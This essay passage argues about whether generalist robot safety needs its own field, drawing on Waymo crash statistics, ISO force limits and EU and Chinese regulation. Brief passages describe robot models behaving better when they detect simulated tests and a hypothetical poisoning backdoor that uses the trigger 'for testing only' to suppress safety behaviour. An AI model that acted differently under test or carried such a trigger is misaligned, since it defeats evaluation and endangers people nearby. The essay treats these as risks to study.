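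Slow recalls matter more when every robot in a fleet runs the same model. Suppose each of 10,000 robots has a one in 10,000 chance of making a dangerous mistake on any given day. If the mistakes are independent, the fleet makes about one a day, and the company soon learns that something is wrong. If the robots share a model and one rare condition triggers the same mistake in all of them at once, the average is still one a day, but the company gets no early warning before a day with 10,000 mistakes, which happens about once every 27 years.

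Some changes would be hard to reverse even if every robot worked properly. Alt and colleagues note that companies have already redesigned warehouses and ports around machines. As this spreads, people may no longer know how to do the work or even supervise it. Alt and colleagues compare the result to cities built for cars, which planners have struggled for years to change back.

### From guarantees to estimates

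The forum post that calls bumps a solved problem offers a more technical reason for treating robots separately. Suppose an AI agent is going to edit a company's database. Engineers can test it on an exact copy, require approval for each change, log everything it does and restore a backup if it makes a mess. These safeguards work because the agent's whole environment consists of data. Robots have similar safeguards, but they are weaker:

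| Safeguard in software | Counterpart for a robot | Why it gives only an estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on an exact copy | Testing in a simulator | The simulator never fully matches the real room |
| Dry run | Prediction by a world model, which has learned how surroundings respond to actions | The prediction can be wrong |
| Log of events | Record of sensor data and decisions | The record shows what the robot's software inferred, which may not be what happened |
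| Block on forbidden actions | Safety filter | The filter relies on what the robot perceives |

Approval and rollback are even harder to reproduce in robots. A supervisor may not have time to approve a robot's response to a falling load, and an injury such as a burned hand can't be rolled back. Even stopping may be dangerous. A drone that stops its motors in flight will fall, and a robot that freezes while holding a hot pan may leave it where it can burn someone. The robot has to find an action that is safe in its current situation, and find it in time.

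Alt and colleagues see a further problem with simulators. Language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. If robot models learned to recognise a simulated room, they might behave better there than in a real one, and simulated tests would make them look safer than they are. Real tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can ethically stage the worst cases with real people.

The post overstates the contrast with software. Nobody can unsend an email or recall a leaked medical record, and developers can't copy the world in which an AI agent deals with strangers on the internet. Conversely, a fenced robot arm repeating one movement is fairly easy to simulate. The guarantees seem to depend on whether the environment is closed, and generalist robots lose them because they work in open environments. But robots still differ from internet agents in that their mistakes can injure people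 directly.

### How neglected is it?

The startups in Häon and Stocking's table have raised a total of $18.7 billion. As far as Häon and Stocking know, dedicated funding for the safety of their models "rounds to zero". The two figures are not fully comparable. Investors' money also pays for factories and sales, and the total includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, whose models have uses besides robotics. The figure for dedicated funding also excludes safety work inside companies, such as that of Google DeepMind's team.

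Governments have also funded some research. DARPA (2020), the US military's research agency, was already funding work on assuring the safety of vehicles and other physical systems that rely on machine learning. A newer DARPA programme, which stopped taking applications in January 2025, focuses on robots that run on foundation models. It offered researchers up to $300,000 for a year-long study, according to the news site MeriTalk. Even 100 such awards would total $30 million, or 0.16% of what the startups raised. The claim that safety funding rounds to zero is therefore roughly right as a ratio, though some funding exists. DARPA's reason for the programme also supports Häon and Stocking, because it considers existing methods of assuring learning systems inadequate for these robots.

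Much robot safety research is decades old, and *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists some of its main tools. Model predictive control repeatedly plans a short way ahead while staying within set limits. Control barrier functions set a mathematical boundary that a controller must not cross, and temporal logic expresses rules about the order of events in a form that software can check. Häon and Stocking call this literature rich but say that it deals almost entirely with narrow tasks, where engineers can define safety clearly.

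*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) partly supports that description. It reviewed 121 peer-reviewed studies published between 2021 and 2025, or about 24 a year. Most were about physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls, and fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or ethics. The review had no category for semantic safety, so it can't show how much work there was on robots that hand people the wrong thing.

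Research on robots run by large AI models has grown quickly since then. At least five surveys of their safety or security came out between April and September 2026. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) was the earliest, and *SoK* (2026) covered security and privacy. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers and compared their survey with nine earlier ones. Many of the 500 papers are about vision or language models without bodies, and Li and colleagues still consider the safety problems particular to embodied AI underexamined. The number of surveys may also overstate the amount of research, since several can cover the same few papers.

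The survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, gives yearly figures. It covers research on attacking such robots and other embodied systems, and on defending them:

| Records | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to 15 August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 1 | 5 | 21 | 30 |
| Defences | 0 | 3 | 8 | 27 | 23 |

Capability research has grown at least as fast. Reuss (2025), in *State of VLA Research at ICLR 2026*, searched submissions to a leading machine learning conference for "Vision-Language-Action" and found 1 for 2024, 9 for 2025 and 164 for 2026. Safety is not among the eight research trends Reuss names in the 2026 submissions. *What 1,228 Vision-Language-Action Papers Say About the Robot Data Problem*, a blog post from Label Studio, a data-labelling software company, covers papers from February 2023 to June 2026, drawn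 from a scan of 53,800 robotics papers.

Nobody seems to have counted safety and capability papers together, so any ratio has to combine separate counts. Liu and colleagues list 119 records, and the 49 that concern VLAs equal about 4% of Label Studio's count of 1,228. This comparison is rough because the two counts used different methods and stopped at different dates. The share of safety work is probably higher than 4%, since Liu and colleagues looked mainly at deliberate attacks. Even if it were three times as high, about seven in eight papers would not be about safety.

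Existing work is also uneven. About three-quarters of the defences in the survey involve the robot's actions or the commands and tools that produce them. Only two concern what the robot remembers or looks up, although a false memory could affect its behaviour for months. Liu and colleagues warn that paper counts measure researchers' attention and do not show which dangers are greatest. On this evidence, robot safety as a whole is not neglected, but research on the safety of generalist robots is a small, fast-growing subject with very little work in some areas.

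Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Perlo and colleagues call the risks of embodied AI "critically understudied" and want governments to invest in more research, including hardware that is harder to hack and tests of how robots behave in groups. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond alignment*, call for layered safeguards that take context into account. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the senior researcher on that paper, says that alignment research has made substantial progress with chatbots but not with robots. *Beyond alignment* and the paper by Perlo and colleagues share three authors, so their support is not fully independent. Perlo and colleagues also expect some of the research to go through national AI safety institutes and some through the regulators of industries such as healthcare and construction,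 which would increase robot safety research without necessarily creating a separate field.

### Progress by borrowing

Häon and Stocking call robot safety "tractable", meaning that researchers can readily find useful projects and make progress on them, not that the problem is easy to solve. As evidence, they cite three kinds of method that have already moved into robotics from elsewhere. Researchers have taken techniques for reading and adjusting a language model's internal activity and used them on VLAs. Others have extended reachability analysis, which works out from which states a robot can still avoid danger, to the internal representations of learned policies. A third group has adapted chatbot tests based on written principles into questions about physical hazards.

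Proponents argue that a well-chosen project can yield a publishable result within a single research cycle, though such a result may still be far from making robots safer. Few people know robotics, AI alignment and safety engineering at once, and few university groups have the robots, simulators and computing power the research needs. A new field could help by training people and sharing equipment.

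This argument is in some tension with the claim that robots need their own research, because the more easily methods carry over from language models, the less reason there is for a new field. Häon and Stocking can reply that the methods carry over only after someone has adapted them, and that few people are doing that work. That is a reasonable answer for now, but it suggests that part of the field's work could be temporary.

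### If some of the premises fail

A few large grants could end the neglect of robot safety, but a separate field would still make sense. Aviation safety is a discipline even though many people work on it. The only part of the argument that would no longer hold is the claim that the next researcher or dollar should go to robot safety.

The most alarming forecasts could be wrong, and robots might never build weapons or copy themselves. They would still have accidents, and accidents alone were enough reason to have dedicated safety engineers for factory machines.

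Häon and Stocking also argue, more speculatively, that general AI might emerge from robotics, because acting in the physical world may be an especially good way to learn. Concentrating nearly all safety research on language models is therefore risky, and robot safety research is a hedge. If general AI comes from language models instead, the hedge will have been unnecessary, but robots in homes will be just as dangerous.

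The case for a separate field depends on the premise that robots need methods that other researchers would not produce anyway. Without that premise, importance and neglect would justify only hiring more people, who could join existing teams. Alt and colleagues say they would doubt that robot models need their own safety methods if strong physical skills could emerge from training on text alone. They would still want research on monitoring robots quickly enough to intervene, and on specifying safe behaviour in the physical world. According to the forum post about guarantees and estimates, evaluating robots would similarly become an ordinary benchmarking problem if safety results from a simulator reliably held for the real machine.

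Irreversible harm and unreliable testing are therefore the strongest grounds for a separate field. Both problems would remain even if funding increased, no robot ever pursued a goal of its own, and safety training for language models carried over perfectly to robots. A model with excellent judgment still has to act on what its cameras show, and before it enters a home, someone has to find out how often it will be wrong. But this is a stronger case for treating robot safety as a distinct research problem than for creating separate institutions, because the people building the robot may be best placed to measure its errors.

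## The case for doing safety inside capability work

Sinha and colleagues argue against waiting until a generalist robot is capable before working on its safety, because by then its developers have made many of the decisions that limit how safe it can be. They follow a robot through six stages: data, architecture, training, uncertainty, deployment and hardware. At most of these stages, a choice that looks like a capability decision also affects safety, and some of these choices are hard to reverse.

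### Six stages of a robot's life

Developers mostly collect and release recordings of experts succeeding at a task, so a robot that learns only from them never sees a failure. It might have thousands of examples of someone carrying a full pan to the table and none of a pan starting to tip. When a pan does tip, the robot has nothing to imitate. Correcting this later means gathering new data and training again. Recording unsafe situations can also endanger people and robots. Sinha and colleagues think researchers have hardly explored the trade-off between the need for this data and the danger of collecting it.

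Developers next choose how to divide up the software. They can separate a planner, which reasons in words and applies rules about what things mean, from a controller that keeps the movements physically feasible. People can read the planner's reasoning, but a mismatch between the two parts can cause dangerous behaviour that neither would produce alone. A VLA learns the whole path from image to movement, which avoids the fixed boundary but also removes an obvious place to inspect. Developers also decide what the robot can remember. A robot that loosened the lid of a jar ten minutes ago should not now lift the jar by its lid, but a rule about loose lids will not help if the robot has no way to remember loosening it.

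Robot training usually starts from a vision-language model that another company trained on internet data, and the robot can inherit that model's hidden flaws. Sinha and colleagues imagine someone planting text in the data that repeatedly pairs the phrase "for testing only" with instructions to suppress safety behaviour. A robot built on that model might drop its precautions whenever an instruction contained the phrase. Its developers often can't inspect the original data, and replacing the model would mean repeating all the training they had done on top of it. Language-model developers add much of their models' safety in a later round of training, but most robotics work still concentrates on the first round. The later round is also harder with robots, because real-world practice has the same drawbacks as real-world testing, and world models make poor predictions about situations missing from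 their training data.

Even a well-trained robot will meet situations its training did not cover, and it needs some way to recognise them. One classical method trains several models and treats disagreement between them as a warning, but this takes too much computation with models this large. Another compares the new situation with the training data, which the developers may not have. Sinha and colleagues see more promise in conformal prediction, which uses trial cases with known answers to work out how many options the robot must keep so that the right one is among them, say, 95% of the time. If several options remain, the robot can ask a person. Developers can add conformal prediction to a finished model, so the argument for starting safety work early is weaker at this stage.

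Before deploying a robot, developers have to decide what happens when it recognises trouble. If it calls a person too often, the operators can't keep up and the robot is no longer very useful. If software steps in instead, that software has to recognise hazards in every task the robot can do. Sinha and colleagues write that guardrails may need to be "safety generalists" themselves. A company that leaves safety until the end may therefore find that the safety system is nearly as hard to build as the robot.

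Hardware is the clearest example of a decision that is hard to undo. A robot that can't smell may serve spoiled milk even if its judgment is good, and a software update can't add the missing sensor. The same is true of whole-body touch sensors, which would let a robot control how it presses against someone as well as detect the contact, and of soft materials, which reduce the damage when control fails.

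Li and colleagues add a reason to expect this work to continue for as long as robots improve. Their survey is built on what they call capability–risk duality, the idea that each new capability brings its own vulnerabilities. An attacker can fool a face-recognition gate only about what it sees, but can also use conversation to corrupt the reasoning of a museum guide robot, or make a robot arm injure people nearby. If they are right, the people who add a capability could be the first to notice the risk it brings. However, the duality is a way of organising a survey of attacks, and nobody has measured it. Some capabilities reduce risk, as better vision would for a robot working near a toddler.

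The six stages show that early decisions limit what later safety work can do. They don't show that a capability team would make those decisions well on its own. The evidence also doesn't include a comparison between robots that companies built with safety integrated from the start and robots they made safe afterwards, since hardly any generalist robots exist to compare.

### Bridges that stay up

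The idea that safety is part of competence is older than generalist robots. In Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), a book of interviews, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that "a bridge that falls down is simply not a good bridge". Civil engineers don't treat staying up as a special feature, because it is part of what "bridge" means. Russell wants the same to hold for AI, so that a system would be called good only if people could control it, correct it and switch it off.

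The comparison with bridge engineering has been popular. 80,000 Hours used it in 2019 to introduce a podcast interview with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind, remarking that nobody leaves a bridge's safety to a few "bridge not falling down engineers". The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, later summarised Kohli's view in a passage that Bensinger reproduced in *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview*. According to that summary, alignment and robustness problems arise throughout the development of machine learning systems, so everyone in the field has to give them some attention, and the line between safety research and other research blurs.

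However, Russell said that people in AI *need* to define it this way, which implies that they did not yet do so. The objective used to train robot policies, for instance, still has no term for harm. Bridges are also a favourable example, because everybody agrees on what counts as a bridge falling down, and a fallen bridge is neither safe nor useful. In the peanut example, the robot can do the task it was given and still be unsafe. Its makers can call the handover incompetent only if they have first made the guest's health part of the task.

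### What Waymo's crashes show

Self-driving cars are the best available test, because they are robots that the public already encounters in large numbers. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis. It builds the driving software and decides when a new version is safe enough to release, using its own approval guidelines and safety case.

Waymo announced its latest crash comparison in September 2026. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The results for injury crashes vary a good deal by type:

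| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

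Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault, and a car presumably can't do much to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers build the human baseline from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where the taxis run. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road the comparison covers, which excludes freeways. They count crashed vehicles per mile, because a collision between two human drivers puts two cars in the records while a Waymo collision usually involves one Waymo. They give more weight to the parts of each city where the taxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road safety regulator estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police.

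That last correction is the easiest to dispute, but Waymo's crash rate is lower even without it. The corrected human rate is 3.77 crashed vehicles per million miles, against 0.67 for Waymo. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and the reduction would still be about 74%. The serious-injury figures use no such correction.

Waymo chose the methods, though it publishes the data and its researchers have put the methods through peer review. Other evidence also suggests that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and counted 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Austin was the exception, with a higher rate for Waymo than for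 people, as Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they count a different outcome over a later period, so they don't explain the earlier result. Insurance records don't depend on police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving the newest cars. The insurer Swiss Re did that work with Waymo, so it is not fully independent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks only at the mix of crash types, so it needs no mileage figures, and it also finds that intersection and single-vehicle crashes fall most.

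A company can therefore develop safety alongside its product and end up with a machine that injures far fewer people than the drivers it replaces. Waymo's record is probably the best success for the integrated view in robotics, but it is not a controlled test. There is no equivalent company that gave safety to a separate organisation, and Waymo itself employs dedicated safety researchers and must report its crashes to a federal regulator. The average crash rate for human drivers also includes people who were drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. It also says that the comparison with human drivers does not establish whether its cars are safe enough.

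The baseline excludes freeways, where Waymo's record is much worse. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026) reports that Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide in May 2026 after they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones. After Waymo made a fix, three of its cars drove into an active closure on US 101. In November the California Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from every freeway in the state, calling its operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Hatlestad, who campaigns on transport for a climate group, also lists harms that don't appear in crash counts, such as driverless cars blocking ambulances and fire crews.

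### From streets to kitchens

In driving, nearly any contact between a car and something other than the road is a failure, which gives engineers a clear target and lets outsiders count the failures. Household work involves a lot of contact. A robot meant to help someone out of bed would have a perfect crash record if it never touched anybody, but it couldn't do the job. It has to hold the person firmly enough that they don't fall and gently enough that they don't bruise, and the right grip is different for a person with brittle bones.

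The freeway failures involved hazards that a driver recognizes by knowing what cones and signs mean. A lane that a road crew has closed may look clear and drivable for some distance. Similarly, drivers must not pass a stopped school bus because children may be crossing. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after some of them had illegally passed such buses. These hazards are more like the peanuts than the swinging arm, and they seem to be where an otherwise excellent driver still struggles. A home has many more hazards of this kind than a street does, and fewer signs to mark them.

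Homes also lack a human baseline to compare robots against. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles on the streets in Waymo's comparison, so a company would need about 14 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. That is a lot of driving, but the target is known. There seems to be no equivalent for lifting a grandparent or cooking near a child, where police don't write accident reports and nobody records how often people do the task. A household-robot team could believe it had made safety part of its product and have no good way to find out that it was wrong.

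### A team that marks its own work

The main objection to the integrated view is that a team rewarded for capability will sacrifice safety. This can happen without anyone being reckless, because each decision to skip a safety measure can look reasonable by itself. Recording failures takes time that could be spent teaching the robot to fold shirts, and covering its whole body with touch sensors makes it more expensive. Sinha and colleagues describe a small version of this problem, warning that people who collect training data may have an incentive to maximise its volume even if its quality suffers.

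Russell argues in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015) that companies have a "huge economic incentive" to get a household robot's values right. If a robot finds the fridge empty and puts the cat in the oven for the children's dinner, he says, people will stop buying robots. This incentive covers even mistakes too rare for any buyer to discover in advance, provided that they make the news. But Russell says in Ford's interview that such an incident would finish the whole domestic robot industry. The company that cut corners would then bear only part of the loss and its careful competitors the rest, so each company has less incentive to be careful than the industry as a whole. The incentive is weaker still for harms that never make the news, such as an owner's growing dependence on the robot. Russell also accepts that some parties may pursue capability and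 disregard safety. Experiments are needed to find out how often the two conflict.

Defenders of integration can also reply that "integrated" describes how people design a robot and leaves open who approves it. The designers can consider safety at all six stages while somebody else tests the result and has the power to reject it. Sinha and colleagues want a robot's safety case to include deliberate attempts to make the robot misbehave, and evaluation to continue after release, as it does for self-driving cars. Outsiders could do much of that work. The integrated view doesn't rule out specialist research either. Four of the five authors work at universities, and several of the problems they list, such as how a robot can recognise the unfamiliar, are too open-ended for a team working to a launch deadline.

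The freeway ban shows how such a division can work. Waymo noticed the problem and withdrew its cars without waiting for an order, as one would hope an integrated team would. It then misjudged its own fix. The regulator, which had no part in the design, could stop the cars but not repair them, so the ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). Waymo has also restricted its freeway driving in other states while it evaluates the cars' performance. One episode can't settle how independent the checkers need to be, but it suggests that even a capable, well-funded team with a strong safety record benefits from some independent checks.

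Outside checkers also depend on the team for information. California requires Waymo to report where its cars stop away from the kerb and for how long. Hatlestad complains that Waymo has redacted these details from the public record as confidential, so people outside the company and the regulator can't work out how long a stalled taxi holds up an ambulance.

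## The case that product standards and law are enough

California could order Waymo off its freeways because the state already had rules for driverless cars and an agency to enforce them. People who hold the fourth view would treat all robots in much the same way. They see a robot as a product, like a car or a lift, and think the usual controls on dangerous products already form a safety track. Manufacturers analyse hazards and follow standards, outside bodies certify some of the results, and courts award damages when a product injures people.

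### Tools with owners

In 2010 two British research councils brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss how society should handle robots. The group's five rules went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues published them formally in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The group rejected Asimov's laws partly because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, but mainly because Asimov addressed his laws to the robot. The group considers robots tools, so its own rules are for the people who design, sell and use robots.

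Under one rule, robots are products whose makers should use processes that assure safety and security. Boden and colleagues point out that this problem is not new, since kite marks, national and international standards and software testing already help to keep household appliances and toys safe. Another rule makes people responsible for complying with the law. If a robot malfunctions and causes damage, "a human will be to blame". Boden and colleagues suggest a register like the one Britain keeps for cars, to help victims find that human. They note that the law can already divide liability between designers and users when a design fault combines with a user's modification.

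This view allows designers to give a robot rules of its own. Winfield, who helped write the principles, later built the robot that intercepted stand-in humans on their way to a hole. Under the principles, the designer would still be responsible for that robot's choices.

Boden and colleagues thought the existing rules were incomplete. They wanted the robotics industry to adopt or develop standards and tests as soon as possible, and they went further than the law by opposing any robot armed to protect itself. They claimed that familiar institutions could keep robots safe, even if those institutions still had a lot of work to do.

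The philosopher Boddington (2016) replied that safety is only a minimum ethical goal, and that using a robot can replace a responsible person with a machine that isn't responsible for anything. A care worker who ignores a resident's chest pain is responsible for doing so. If a robot misses the same pain, nobody in the room had a duty to notice it. The people responsible may be engineers who have never met the resident, although the law can still make them pay.

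### From hazard to protective function

The product approach has a well-established method. Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to pass metal parts to a worker at a bench. An engineer first lists the hazards: the arm could hit the worker's chest, trap a hand against the bench or drop a part on a foot. For each hazard, the engineer estimates the risk from how bad the injury would be, how often the worker is exposed and how easily the worker could get out of the way.

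The engineer then reduces the risk, preferably by changing the design, for instance by rounding the gripper's edges. If that isn't enough, the engineer adds protective functions, such as a speed limit or a stop triggered by contact. The greater the risk, the more reliable these functions must be. Finally, somebody checks that they work. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* describes a measuring device with human-like mechanical properties that the German accident insurers' institute for occupational safety built for this purpose. Engineers can let the robot strike the device and compare the readings with the permitted limits. If a reading is too high, they revise the design and measure again.

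The analysis has to cover the whole job, including any tool the robot holds. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asks whether a robot with limited power and force is acceptable beside people if it is handling a knife. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) now lets only an application, not a robot, count as collaborative under the 2025 revision of its standard for installing industrial robots. Using an arm to hand someone a sponge might therefore qualify, while using the same arm to hand over a blade might not.

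### How fast an arm may move

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, describes four ways for people and robots to share a workspace. Only one of them, power and force limiting, allows contact with a moving robot. It starts from the largest force that a part of the body should have to bear and uses it to calculate the robot's maximum speed.

Zanella and colleagues reconstruct the derivation. They treat the robot and the body part as two masses, with a spring between them to represent soft tissue. When the robot hits the person, the spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed. At that moment the spring holds the most energy and pushes hardest. Conservation of momentum gives the energy that has gone into the spring:

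½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

Here v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, and μ is called the reduced mass. A spring of stiffness k that pushes with force F holds energy F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v = F / √(μk)

For a brief blow to the chest, engineers commonly use a force limit of 280 newtons (N), a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective body mass of 40 kg. This stiffness is towards the soft end of the specification's range, which runs from 10,000 N/m for the abdomen to 150,000 N/m for the skull, according to Inmotion's *ISO/TS 15066 Body Region Force and Pressure Limits*. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, then:

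- 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/10, so μ = 8 kg
- v = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

At that speed, the collision puts about 1.6 joules into the chest. The limit is lower for heavier robots, and for a humanoid with an effective mass of 60 kg it would fall to 0.36 m/s, roughly a quarter of normal walking speed.

The speed is relative, so if a person leans towards the arm at 0.3 m/s, the arm may move at only 0.33 m/s. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if somebody ran into it while it was standing still. The formula also assumes that tissue behaves like a perfect spring, no energy is lost and the person is free to move backwards. If the arm can pin someone against a wall, a stricter limit for clamping applies.

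This calculation shows the fourth view at its strongest, because it is short, anyone can check it, and it doesn't depend on the goal of the robot's policy. But the answer is only as reliable as the 280 N figure behind it.

### Whose pain the limits measure

The limits in ISO/TS 15066 are meant to mark where pain begins. Some come from a study at the University of Mainz, which the German accident insurers commissioned. According to DGUV, the study tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. A machine pressed a probe against 29 places on each person's body with steadily increasing force until the pressure became painful. The results varied greatly from person to person.

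The Mainz study covered slow pressure from a small, fairly hard object. When ISO published the specification, nobody had a complete set of verified limits for blunt contact and sudden blows, so most of the limits were provisional. The insurers paid for further experiments, and *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports the results. Between 2015 and 2019, the researchers tested 112 volunteers in Magdeburg. To test impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum into each volunteer, a little faster each time, until the volunteer said "stop" at the first slight pain. The volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so that they could not tense up before the blow.

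Doctors ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could make someone lose consciousness. Behrens and Pliske therefore estimated the neck limit by multiplying the limit for the jaw muscle by 1.1.

The specification sets the limit for a sudden impact at twice the clamping limit or more, on the grounds that the body tolerates a brief load better. Behrens and Pliske found that the ratio depends on the part of the body:

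| Place on the body | Clamping limit (N) | Impact limit (N) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 70 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Breastbone | 90 | 110 | 1.2 |
| Thigh | 160 | 220 | 1.4 |
| Lower back | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| End joint of forefinger (dominant hand) | 160 | 450 | 2.8 |

Their impact limit for the breastbone is 110 N, well under half of the 280 N in the calculation above. Using 110 N in the formula lowers the permissible speed from 0.63 to 0.25 m/s. The highest pain threshold they recorded at the breastbone was about 240 N, so a blow of 280 N would probably have hurt every volunteer. This result comes from only 20 people, but it suggests the chest limit does not mark the onset of pain.

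The two research groups also disagree about pressure. For slow pressure on the palm of the dominant hand, the Mainz data give a limit of 260 N/cm², while data from a small control group in Magdeburg give 70 N/cm². Behrens and Pliske do not believe that the Mainz limits represent actual pain thresholds, and they cite a South Korean study with results similar to their own. They recommended that future standards use their figures. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO nevertheless kept the 2016 specification's limits unchanged in the 2025 edition of its standard. DGUV expects the next revision to consider the newer results.

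Even with better measurements, a committee would still have to make a value judgment about how many people the limit should protect. The specification uses the third quartile of the measured thresholds, which means that three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at a lower force. Sparing nearly everyone would require a limit near the bottom of the range, and robots would have to move much more slowly.

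Using pain as the limit is also a choice. DGUV explains that, depending on the risk of a collision, the limit can be either the onset of pain or the onset of injury, such as swelling or a small bruise. While the Magdeburg tests were under way, Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, reported a view that the onset of pain was unsuitable because it would restrict robots too much. However, researchers can measure the onset of pain without injuring anyone, and using it as the limit leaves a margin, since Behrens and Pliske found that the forces that hurt are well below those that cause severe injury. Pendulum tests can't settle how much pain a worker should have to accept so that a robot can work faster, because that is part of the question of what counts as harm.

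The choice of volunteers matters more as robots leave factories. Behrens and Pliske accepted only people of working age whom doctors had found healthy, which is reasonable for a limit that protects employees. But household robots may operate around toddlers or older people with brittle bones, and neither study tested anyone like them.

### The rules in December 2026

Standards for fixed robot arms are the most mature. ISO published the current edition of its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, in February 2025 (ISO, 2025). The standard excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and service robots that the public can approach. A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers service robots. Its new edition was awaiting final approval in September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

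The usual way to make a machine safe is to cut its power. Unlike a fenced arm or a vacuum cleaner, though, a humanoid balancing on two legs will then fall over, possibly onto someone. ISO 25785-1, a standard in development, is meant to cover robots that balance, whether on legs or wheels. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, says in ZDNet Korea that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish in about May 2028, which she calls fast for a standard.

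ISO lists the document as a committee draft, which experts are still reviewing. It applies only in workplaces that bar or restrict public access and leaves household robots to other standards, so even in 2028 it will not cover humanoids in homes.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation will apply before these standards are available. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. According to a guide described by Le Fil Robotique, none of five ISO documents relevant to humanoids and legged robots had yet been published. Manufacturers can still sell such robots, but they must show by their own analysis that the robots meet the law's requirements. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that, until harmonised standards exist, this analysis must use current technical standards, and that manufacturers who want to avoid liability must also consider the state of science and technology.

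The EU has also changed how the regulation relates to its AI Act. A machine with AI in a safety role could previously fall under both laws, which Perlo and colleagues complained made the requirements confusing. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended both. According to EUROGIP, a French occupational risk body, it moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so the Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery directly. In principle, manufacturers no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Taylor Wessing adds that the level of protection must remain equivalent, and that manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act until specific standards for AI in machinery exist.

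European legislators have therefore come close to adopting the fourth view by treating a robot that contains AI mainly as a machine. Their stated reason was to avoid overlapping rules, so the change is only weak evidence that machinery law handles AI well.

China is writing rules specifically for humanoid robots. In February 2026 it released its first national standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) reports that more than 120 research institutions, companies and other bodies helped develop the system, and that one of its six parts covers safety and ethics. A draft guideline published in August proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

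The newest step concerns ethics. From 3 to 9 December 2026, China's industry ministry is taking comments on a proposal to write a mandatory national standard for the ethical design of humanoids, together with eight others on subjects such as mechanical and electrical safety, according to 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. No standard is yet in force, as unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) stresses. A robot would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, and get the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It could not encourage emotional dependence, and users could switch off its emotional mode with one touch. Each robot would also carry a unique identifier that nobody could alter. Boden and colleagues had similarly proposed a register of robots and opposed using simulated emotions to exploit vulnerable people.

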